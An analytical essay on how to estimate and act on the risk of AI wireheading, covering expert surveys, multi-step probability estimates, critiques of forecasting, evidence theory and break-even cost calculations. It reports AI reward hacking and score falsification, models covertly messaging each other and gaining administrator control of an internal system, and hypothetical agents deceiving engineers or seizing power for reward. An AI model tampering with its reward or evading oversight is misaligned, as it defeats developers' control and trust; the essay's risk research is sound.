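*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports the largest survey of AI researchers to ask about extinction, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer was a 5% chance that future advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate, randomly chosen group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome arising from people's inability to control advanced AI. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording seems to have affected the answers at least as much as any calculation did.

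In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months exchanging arguments and revising their forecasts. In the final forecasts, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median specialist gave 3%. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so it is mainly of historical interest.

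Neither the survey nor the tournament asked for the probability of wireheading. People who agree on a 5% chance of extinction could give very different probabilities for wireheading, because some may be worried about AI that seeks reward and others about misuse or AI with goals unrelated to reward.

| Estimate | Figure | What separates it from wireheading |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, extinction at any time if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | At least 39% | Leaves out tampering that humanity survives |
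| Carlsmith, catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% | Counts takeovers for any motive |
| Carlsmith, training produces a schemer | About 25% | Leaves out AIs that want reward for its own sake |
| Freitas-Groff, extinction by 2070 | 0.01–17% | Uses past events without reward tampering |
| Grace and colleagues, extinction or disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | Doesn't ask what the AI wants |
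| 2022 tournament, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% or 3%, depending on the group | Doesn't ask what the AI wants |

### A product of four steps

We can use Carlsmith's method to estimate how likely an advanced agent, chosen at random from those in use at some future date, is to wirehead because it wants reward. The ranges below are illustrative, and each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

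| Step | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with rewards shaped the agent's goals | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Reward became its goal | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12 |
| It can reach the process that supplies its reward | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| It tampers with that process | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Product | 0.2% | 44% | 194 |

The first range is fairly narrow because reinforcement learning is already central to how companies train agents, though they might change their methods. Turner's view belongs near the bottom of the second range and Cohen's towards the top.

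The third range depends partly on what developers build. A deployed agent may have no live reward to reach, but one of Turner's commenters pointed out that agents which keep learning after release might have one. An agent may also gain access that nobody gave it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the research institute MIRI, Rogero (2026) reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The models were apparently trying to cheat on tests, and Rogero doesn't report any change to their stored rewards. However, a model with administrator control could plausibly reach them.

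For the fourth step, the low end allows for a patient agent that wants reward but expects to get caught, while the high end fits an agent that takes every opportunity it finds. Telling an agent not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero cites, a model reward hacked in 80% of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The test covered cheating in general, so it is only a rough guide to what an agent would do with its own reward.

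The second step, whether training makes reward a goal, contributes the most uncertainty, nearly half of the total on a logarithmic scale. If everyone agreed that its probability was 0.3, the estimate would range from 1.4% to 22%, and the highest value would be 16 times the lowest instead of 194 times. If they instead agreed only on 0.6 for access, the estimate would still range from 0.5% to 29%. Research on the second step would therefore narrow the estimate more than equally successful research on any other step.

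There is no obvious best guess inside the range. Multiplying the midpoints of the four ranges gives about 8%. Multiplying their geometric midpoints (the square root of the low end times the high end) gives about 3%.

### How multiplying can mislead

Carlsmith discusses several biases in this kind of calculation, all of which affect the four steps. For example, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. Suppose a forecaster thinks half of advanced agents will be able to reach their reward and enters 0.5 for the third step. But agents that want reward will look for ways to reach it. If a quarter of agents want reward, and 80% of those gain access compared with 40% of the rest, the overall rate is 50%, but the correct figure for the third step is 0.8, the rate among agents that want reward. Entering 0.5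 makes the final answer more than a third too low.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. Many people hesitate to put anything above 90%, so each extra step lowers the product whether or not it adds a real obstacle. Twelve steps at 90% each give 28%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much of the bias, since he had grown used to the six-step version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

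Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps also covers only one path to the result. Carlsmith thought that scenarios outside his six steps might add a percentage point or two. The omissions could be larger for wireheading. Byrnes pointed out that an agent may stumble into tampering and have the habit reinforced without ever wanting reward, and a developer may also deliberately train an agent to want reward. If the four steps give 8%, and there is a 10% chance of wireheading some other way when those steps don't produce it, the total is about 17%.

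Using fewer steps can cause the opposite error, because a single step may hide several conditions. The step "it tampers", for example, requires the agent to notice the opening, judge that the attempt is worth the risk and carry it out without a mistake. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%. A forecaster who gave the whole step 90% would overestimate its probability by about three quarters.

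## Is there a good case that no reliable estimate is available?

There is a good case that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI seizing power to protect its reward. The case is much weaker for single acts of tampering, because researchers can count those today. A stable preference for reward falls in between, because there is some relevant evidence but people disagree about how to use it.

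### Uncertainty without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction, and wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) doubts that anyone has grounds for putting the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years at 10% rather than 60%.

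Uncertainty of this kind comes in degrees. Sunstein calls it "bounded" when people know that a probability lies between, say, 10% and 20% but know nothing more. A range from 1% to 99% is close to complete uncertainty. The four-step calculation for wireheading gave a range from 0.2% to 44%, and even those limits were illustrative.

Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel use the broader term "deep uncertainty", which includes cases where people don't know the right model and cases where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Both apply to wireheading, since Turner and Cohen disagree about what training does to an agent and about how likely wireheading is. The list of possibilities may also be incomplete. For example, someone who divides their credence among four goals that an AI might have could be missing a fifth. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that this problem affects any estimate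 of AI catastrophe.

Sunstein argues that people can face uncertainty without probabilities, which some economists deny. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. Similarly, a developer who leaves a score file writable is acting as if tampering were unlikely, but we can't infer from that how likely tampering is.

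### What "reliable" could mean

People might call an estimate reliable because it comes from well-calibrated forecasters, because different methods give roughly the same number, or because informed people agree on it. An estimate can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes how a prominent thinker's guess of 5% could spread through a community until it looked like a consensus, even though the number might be badly wrong.

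Estimates of extinction risk vary widely with the method used to get them. titotal reports a survey in which college graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

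Informed people don't agree either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares forecasters worried about AI with sceptical forecasters. The questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to concern alignment research, while those that mattered most to the sceptics tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. More evidence might therefore not bring the groups together, because a result that changed one group's minds could leave the other's unchanged.

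### The argument that every method fails

The fullest argument against using these numbers comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their concern is with governments' use of forecasts. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they accept that it may help companies. But a government that restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, has to justify this to the people who lose by it. A probability can't justify the restriction unless the forecaster can explain where it came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three possible sources.

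One way to estimate a probability is from past frequencies, which works well when the past cases resemble the new one. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to estimate, but even a country leaving the euro, which had never happened, resembles other failed negotiations. For AI catastrophe, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

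Plenty of data doesn't always solve this problem. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear mathematical pattern, and extends the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven. A slight departure from the pattern over that range could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

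Theory can sometimes fill such a gap. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as size rises. They also use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The unknowns in AI, however, concern technological progress and how people govern it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable way to model them.

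The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", because a forecaster with neither frequencies nor theory has nothing to base a judgement on. They looked at the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, where even well-informed participants' answers differed by a factor of 100 or more, and found mostly speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Better models wouldn't fully solve the problem, since no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong.

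### Why a track record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we shouldn't trust unexplained forecasts of AI catastrophe just because the forecaster has been right before, though we often do this on other subjects. They argue this partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and partly because a good overall record can hide large errors about rare events.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a different set of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of the better score?

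The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. The calculation then goes roughly as follows:

1. The floor matters for only a share ε of events, or 1 in 100.
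2. On those events, F's average advantage is about ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score.
3. Over all events, the advantage is therefore about ε² = 0.0001 or ε³ = 0.000001.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a typical error of √(0.1/N).
5. This error has to be much smaller than F's advantage, which takes about 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion under the Brier score.

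No forecaster will ever make that many predictions, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

The numbers are so large mainly because F and G predict different events. If they predicted the same events, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. A similar calculation then gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either rule. About 1,000 of those would be for events with a true probability below 1%, and about five of these events would happen.

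Repeated trials can test low probability estimates for tampering, though still not for human extinction. Denison's comparison model never tampered in 100,000 trials. A forecaster who refused to give an estimate below 1% per trial would have expected about 1,000 cases of tampering.

### Are the numbers too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI catastrophe are inflated. People who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause.

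They think scoring rules also lead forecasters to report higher probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone who is unsure should report a number from the upper part of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks a probability lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean, which earns the best expected score, is about 1 in 900.

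It's debatable whether this counts as inflation, since the mean is also the right number to use for a bet. The penalty also can't influence forecasts of extinction in the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because nobody would be left to impose it, so a forecaster who only wanted a good score could safely put the probability of extinction at zero.

### Applying the argument to wireheading

Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss wireheading, and their argument applies very unevenly to the four events that share the name.

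| Event | Past frequencies | Theory | When people could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single act | Counts from tens of thousands of trials | Training reinforces any tampering that raises the reward it uses | Within months |
| A stable preference | Animals, and a few related tests of models | Models of which motives training selects, with unknown inputs | Within years |
| A preference from ordinary training | One o3 run, which measured reward-seeking | The same models, plus a dispute about pretraining | Within years, if companies publish |
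| Seizure of power | None | An argument with six contested assumptions | Perhaps only when it happens |

The objection is weak for single acts. Suppose forecasters predicted how often each of ten new models would tamper in each of 20 coding environments. Testers could score all 200 forecasts as soon as the models came out, which would be enough for a basic check of calibration. The forecasts would apply only to models and environments like those in the test, but an insurer's estimates have the same limitation.

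Reference classes exist for a stable preference, but they give different rates. The rate among rats and mice ran from 8.7% to 100%, depending on the signal and the alternative, which is far more than the 20% variation an insurer can accept. Theory doesn't settle the matter either, because changing the prior in Mallen's selection model could move the answer from 6% to 35%. However, Turner has stated what would prove him wrong, and researchers can check for it in each new generation of models. Within a few years, people could learn whose judgement on these questions deserves trust, even if nobody's does yet.

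The case that no reliable estimate is available is strongest for a seizure of power. No AI has done this before, and Cohen's argument doesn't include an estimate of how likely its assumptions are to hold. The behaviour of current models is weak evidence, since a patient agent would behave well until it could seize power successfully. A forecaster's record of predicting single acts of wireheading wouldn't be much evidence either, just as a record of predicting elections isn't evidence that someone can forecast extinction.

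Making a question easier to settle can also make it less important. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the forecast of 96%, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Similarly, we could settle whether a coding agent falsifies its score in more than half of its runs and still know very little about whether any agent would seize a data centre.

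A reader of their essay raised another difficulty, which is that AI risk has no baseline that leaves out efforts to prevent it. We can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody will try to deflect one, then estimate how much deflection would help. But AI companies already work on controlling their systems as part of making a useful product. For wireheading, forecasters can partly avoid this problem by estimating the chance that a system will tamper with its score if it has write access to it. Developers can then work out how much removing that access would reduce the risk.

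### The case for giving numbers anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, but in vaguer language. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of catastrophe. Readers can't tell whether "likely" means 55% or 95%, so they can't easily say how much they disagree with the claim.

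Giving estimates as numbers also makes inconsistencies easier to find. Suppose someone puts the chance that an AI will seize power for its reward at 1 in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance that a model will take its reward in an honest test by 2030, and say that seeing this happen would raise their first estimate to 1 in 1,000. These answers can't all be right, because the 1% case alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times their total. The inconsistency would be harder to notice if they had said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "worrying".

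Forecasts can also be useful for events without a close precedent. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is a good argument for forecasting wars, which have many partial precedents and whose outcomes soon become known. It supports forecasts of tampering by next year's models much better than forecasts of a takeover.

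Sometimes rough numbers are also unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials to support them. Managers still had to decide whether to launch. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities.

Unreliable methods can't justify an estimate of 0.01% any more than one of 10%, as another reader of the essay pointed out to Narayanan and Kapoor. Such methods can err in either direction. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes modestly gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver assumed that Donald Trump faced six hurdles to the Republican nomination, with a 50% chance of clearing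 each, and so gave him a 2% chance of winning it, which he did.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this reply. They say the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so possible overestimates need more scrutiny than possible underestimates. This principle is reasonable for governments, but it doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is. It also doesn't apply to a company deciding whether to let its agent edit its own score. Removing that access restricts nobody's freedom, so it would be odd to demand a reliable estimate of how likely tampering is first.

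### Must a credence be a single number?

Someone who doesn't know whether the chance of wireheading is 5% or 60% might prefer to give a range instead of a single number. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

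The philosopher James Joyce defends ranges of this kind as "the proper response to unspecific evidence". In his view, even a person with unlimited time and computing power should not settle on one number if the evidence doesn't favor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the idea as a committee whose members each have a precise credence and together represent what you believe. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule.

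Suppose your committee's credences that advanced agents will seize their reward run from 5% to 60%. A model then takes the reward in an honest test, a result the earlier example treated as 20 times more likely if the hypothesis is true. The committee's credences now run from 51% to 97%. You still have no single number, but every member thinks the hypothesis is more likely than not. Evidence can do this only if the starting range has limits. If the committee includes every credence between 0 and 100%, it will still do so after any amount of evidence short of proof.

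Elga thinks ranges lead to bad decisions. He imagines that you will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, on some claim H:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Anyone with a precise credence would take at least one, because bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B above 40%. But if your credence runs from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good to some committee members and bad to others. It then seems permissible to refuse bet A and then bet B, and so miss a certain gain. You could avoid this by always betting on the midpoint, 45%, but then you would be acting on a precise number.

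Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires and that people with imprecise credences can make a sensible series of choices. For example, if you know in advance that both bets are coming, you can compare taking both with taking neither, and every member of the committee prefers taking both.

For forecasting, a more important drawback of ranges is that they are harder to score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters do best only by reporting exactly what they believe, and *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem that no scoring rule for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper. So if forecasters of wireheading switch from numbers to ranges, they avoid false precision but become harder to hold to account. It makes sense to ask for a number for single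 acts, where forecasts can be scored. Nobody can score forecasts of a seizure of power anyway, so little is lost by giving a range. The same is true of Belief and Plausibility, which separate the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it.

### When an average misleads

Forecasters who agree to give a single number still have to choose which one. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that people overestimate the risk of AI catastrophe because they multiply their best guesses for each step and ignore how uncertain those guesses are.

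Bates asked 42 people about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying a typical answer to each question gave 18.7%. He then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. He summarized the results with the geometric mean of the odds, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, and got 1.6%.

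Low answers have such a large effect on the product because high ones can't compensate for them. If four of the six steps are put at 60% and one at 10%, the product is only about 1.3% even if the sixth step is certain. When opinions vary widely, a random combination of six answers will often include at least one very low one.

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion alien civilizations or none, the average would be five billion. That average is misleading here, because we shouldn't be surprised to see none.

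An average of probabilities need not be misleading in the same way. Suppose you think an agent's chance of tampering is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall credence should be 25%, because that is how often agents like this would tamper. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If you were offered a bet in which you win $80 if the agent tampers and lose $20 if it doesn't, it would be worth taking at any credence above 20%, so using 9% would lead you to turn down a good bet. Bates's own results imply a higher figure than his headline figure, since a 5% chance of a risk of at least 50% adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the average by itself. The plain average of his simulated risks is about 9.7%.

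Bates also concedes that the method breaks down if the steps are correlated. They may well be, because someone who finds alignment easy may also expect a misbehaving AI to be contained. A few very low answers have a large influence too, and dropping the lowest tenth raised the estimate from 1.6% to about 7%. Like Carlsmith's calculation, the simulations leave out any other route to catastrophe. They measure how much 42 people disagree, which may be very different from how uncertain any of them should be.

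The effect is much smaller in the four-step calculation for wireheading, because only one of its ranges, the one for the chance that reward becomes the agent's goal, spans an order of magnitude. If every value in each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the product has a median of about 3% and a mean of about 4.5%. The choice between mean and median therefore matters far less than whether the ranges are right.

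Bates argues more convincingly that a single average hides differences that people could investigate. An average tampering rate of 10% could mean that every model tampers in a tenth of its runs, or that one model in ten tampers whenever it can and the rest never do. Running each model a few hundred times, with real access to the score, would help to show which is true of current models.

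## What can be said or decided without a single number?

Experts can report separately how much evidence they have for wireheading, how much they have against it, and how much they don't know, instead of merging all three into one probability. Developers choosing between two actions often need to know only whether the probability is above or below the level at which the two are equally good.

### A die with three hidden faces

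Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Three different numbers describe your prospects of rolling a star:

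- Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim. You know of one star among six faces, so your Belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the weight of evidence against the claim. Two of the six faces can't produce a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.
- A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. This assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones.

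The gap between 17% and 67% comes from your ignorance of the hidden faces. If you looked at them and found exactly one more star, Belief and Plausibility would both become 1/3, and the only uncertainty left would be the randomness of the roll.

Lohn writes such judgements as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the die is written as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

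Two forecasters who both say 25% may have very different triplets. One might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which assigns nothing to ignorance and gives a Plausibility of 25%. The other might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which reflects almost no evidence either way and gives a Plausibility of 99.7%. A new experiment on wireheading should barely change the first forecaster's estimate but could change the second's a lot.

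The same arithmetic can show where a disagreement lies. Lohn considers two groups that put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%. Their triplets could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then agree exactly about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them for triplets, so this is only a possibility. To find out, Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

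Converting a triplet back into a probability is less convincing when ignorance is large. The 25% from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] depends entirely on the ratio of two tiny numbers. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead give about 50%.

### Combining a worried expert with a sceptic

Suppose a worried expert and a sceptic consider the claim that ordinary training will produce a reward optimizer by 2035. The worried expert gives [0.3, 0.1, 0.6] and the sceptic gives [0.05, 0.6, 0.35]. By Lohn's formula, their probabilities are 75% and about 8%.

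Dempster's rule combines the two experts' triplets by multiplying each weight in one by each weight in the other. The product of a weight for evidence and a weight for ignorance counts as evidence, while the product of a weight for the claim and a weight against it counts as conflict.

| | Sceptic: for (0.05) | Sceptic: against (0.6) | Sceptic: ignorance (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried: for (0.3) | 0.015 for | 0.18 conflict | 0.105 for |
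| Worried: against (0.1) | 0.005 conflict | 0.06 against | 0.035 against |
| Worried: ignorance (0.6) | 0.03 for | 0.36 against | 0.21 ignorance |

The totals are 0.15 for, 0.455 against, 0.21 ignorance and 0.185 conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other totals by 1 − 0.185, which gives 0.184 for, 0.558 against and 0.258 ignorance. The combined Belief is therefore about 18% and the Plausibility about 44%.

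Yager's rule uses the same products as Dempster's rule but adds the conflict to ignorance instead of discarding it. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful because people who study wireheading mostly read the same papers. Suppose ten experts read one paper and each reports [0.1, 0, 0.9]. Dempster's rule treats the reports as ten independent pieces of evidence and gives a Belief of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

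Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. With two experts, you multiply their matching weights, take the square root of each product and rescale the results to add up to 1. Pooling ten identical triplets this way, with a tenth root instead of a square root, returns the same triplet.

| Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.184 | 0.442 |
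| Yager's rule | 0.150 | 0.545 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.148 | 0.703 |

The Belief is nearly the same under all three methods, but the Plausibility ranges from 44% to 70%. Logarithmic pooling is probably the best of the three for these experts, so the 44% makes the question look more settled than it is.

### When experts flatly disagree

Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources of evidence conflict strongly. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, recount an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. The rule discards all the conflicting evidence, which leaves the tumour as the only diagnosis, with a Belief of 100%.

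The same could happen with predictions of what training makes an AI want. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that it will want to complete its tasks, and another is 99% sure that it will have a hidden long-term goal. If each assigns the remaining 1% to the AI wanting reward, the rule's result is that the AI will certainly want reward.

This happens because each expert has declared the other's favourite answer impossible. If an analyst reduces both experts' weights by a tenth and assigns that tenth to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of only about 1% that the AI will want reward, and about 47% for each expert's favourite. Sentz and Ferson describe this kind of discounting as one way to handle conflict. They also describe Yager's rule, which assigns almost all the weight in the original example to ignorance.

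Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, construct a case in which the rule returns one expert's opinion unchanged, however small the conflict, even though the other expert also has relevant evidence. Here too, the dominant expert has ruled out one possibility completely. Tchamova and Dezert prefer a rival rule from a theory that bears Dezert's name. But Bayes' rule has a similar weakness, since no evidence can raise a prior of zero. A simpler remedy is therefore to avoid assigning zero to anything that could happen.

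Lohn concedes that the results can be strange and depend on the method. Experts still have to invent the numbers, and they have had less practice with triplets than with probabilities. He defends triplets mainly as a clearer way to think and talk about risk, not a more accurate one. Triplets have an obvious potential for misuse because a claim nobody has investigated has a Plausibility of 100%. A high Plausibility is therefore a reason to investigate a claim, but by itself a poor reason to act on it.

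### Inventing disasters and pricing them separately

Experts can't assess a scenario that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group should invent detailed AI disasters and another should estimate their likelihood and cost. They take the idea from a survey in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their own losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday.

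Their procedure has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario, including who does what and in what order.
2. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into an overall figure for the risk.
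5. It publishes the scenario and the figure.
6. It writes a new scenario and starts again.

In one possible scenario, the company moves the coding agent to a new system and accidentally gives it write access to its score file. Two days later the agent starts giving itself full marks. Training reinforces this for three weeks before anyone notices, and the company has to repeat a $20 million training run. If the underwriters expect this once in 50 years, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of the scenario would underestimate this loss by an average of $300,000 a year.

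Keeping the two groups apart lets the underwriters give a frightening story a probability close to zero, even though the writers may get carried away by it. Carpenter and colleagues focus on "red line" events, whose expected cost would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. They show that the procedure could trigger a ban by mistake if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. The procedure helps only if the underwriters correct their estimates more strongly as the scenarios become more extreme.

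The insurance precedent is weaker than it looks, because the survey questions are mainly about losses, not probabilities. The company's accountants could say what repeating a training run would cost, but they have no better way than anyone else to estimate how often an agent will tamper. Separate underwriting therefore doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such probabilities have no sound basis. Carpenter and colleagues also calculate that analysts who don't speculate underestimate the risk, but they measure the error against the speculators' estimate, so their method largely guarantees the result.

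Publishing the scenarios could also show a misaligned AI which actions people are watching for, and it could then choose one that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private.

A detailed scenario can be useful even if nobody trusts its probability, because it shows the point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the example, that point is the change of permissions on 3 March. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes most AI scenarios so far as strategic and illustrative. Scenarios of that kind are rarely detailed enough to identify such a point.

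### Break-even probabilities

Suppose a measure costs c and would prevent a share r of the cases in which an agent causes a loss L. If p is the probability of the loss without the measure, the measure is worth taking when p × r × L is greater than c. The break-even probability is therefore

p* = c/(rL)

The table compares a cheap measure with a very costly one. All the costs and effects are invented.

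| Measure | Cost | Loss it might prevent | Share prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score on a machine the agent can't write to | $20,000 | A spoiled training run, $20 million | 80% | 0.125% |
| Stop using reward to train agents that plan over long periods, across the industry | $200 billion | A seizure of power, $20 trillion | 50% | 2% |

The four-step calculation put the chance that an agent wireheads between 0.2% and 44%. The separate machine is cheap enough to be worth using whenever that chance is above 0.125%, so it is worth using anywhere in this range. It saves an expected $32,000 at the bottom of the range and about $7 million at the top. Turner and Cohen could both recommend it even if they disagreed completely about what training does to an agent.

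The conclusion is robust, but it depends on how well the measure works. If the agent could usually bypass the barrier, for example by deceiving the engineer, the measure might prevent only 10% of cases. The break-even probability would then be 1%, and someone whose estimate is at the bottom of the range should decline the measure. If they took it anyway, they would waste only about $16,000.

Whether to take the costly measure depends on the number. In the earlier example, Carlsmith's original 5% gives a little over 1% for a takeover in pursuit of reward, which is below the break-even level of 2%. His later figure of more than 10% gives more than 2.5%, which is above it. He revised his estimate within about a year, and that revision alone would reverse the decision.

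People who agree about the probability may still disagree about the measure, because the other inputs are just as uncertain. The break-even probability would be 0.2% for someone who values the loss at $200 trillion, but 20% for someone who expects the measure to prevent only 5% of cases because developers elsewhere would carry on. The calculation would also change if the designs discussed earlier succeeded in removing the incentive to tamper, because companies could then keep long-horizon agents at a lower risk.

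### Choosing across a range

Robust Decision Making, a method associated with the research organisation RAND, is designed for choices like this. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes how analysts use computers to test each strategy against a very large number of plausible futures instead of predicting which one will happen. They look for the conditions under which a strategy fails, and for strategies that do acceptably well across many futures.

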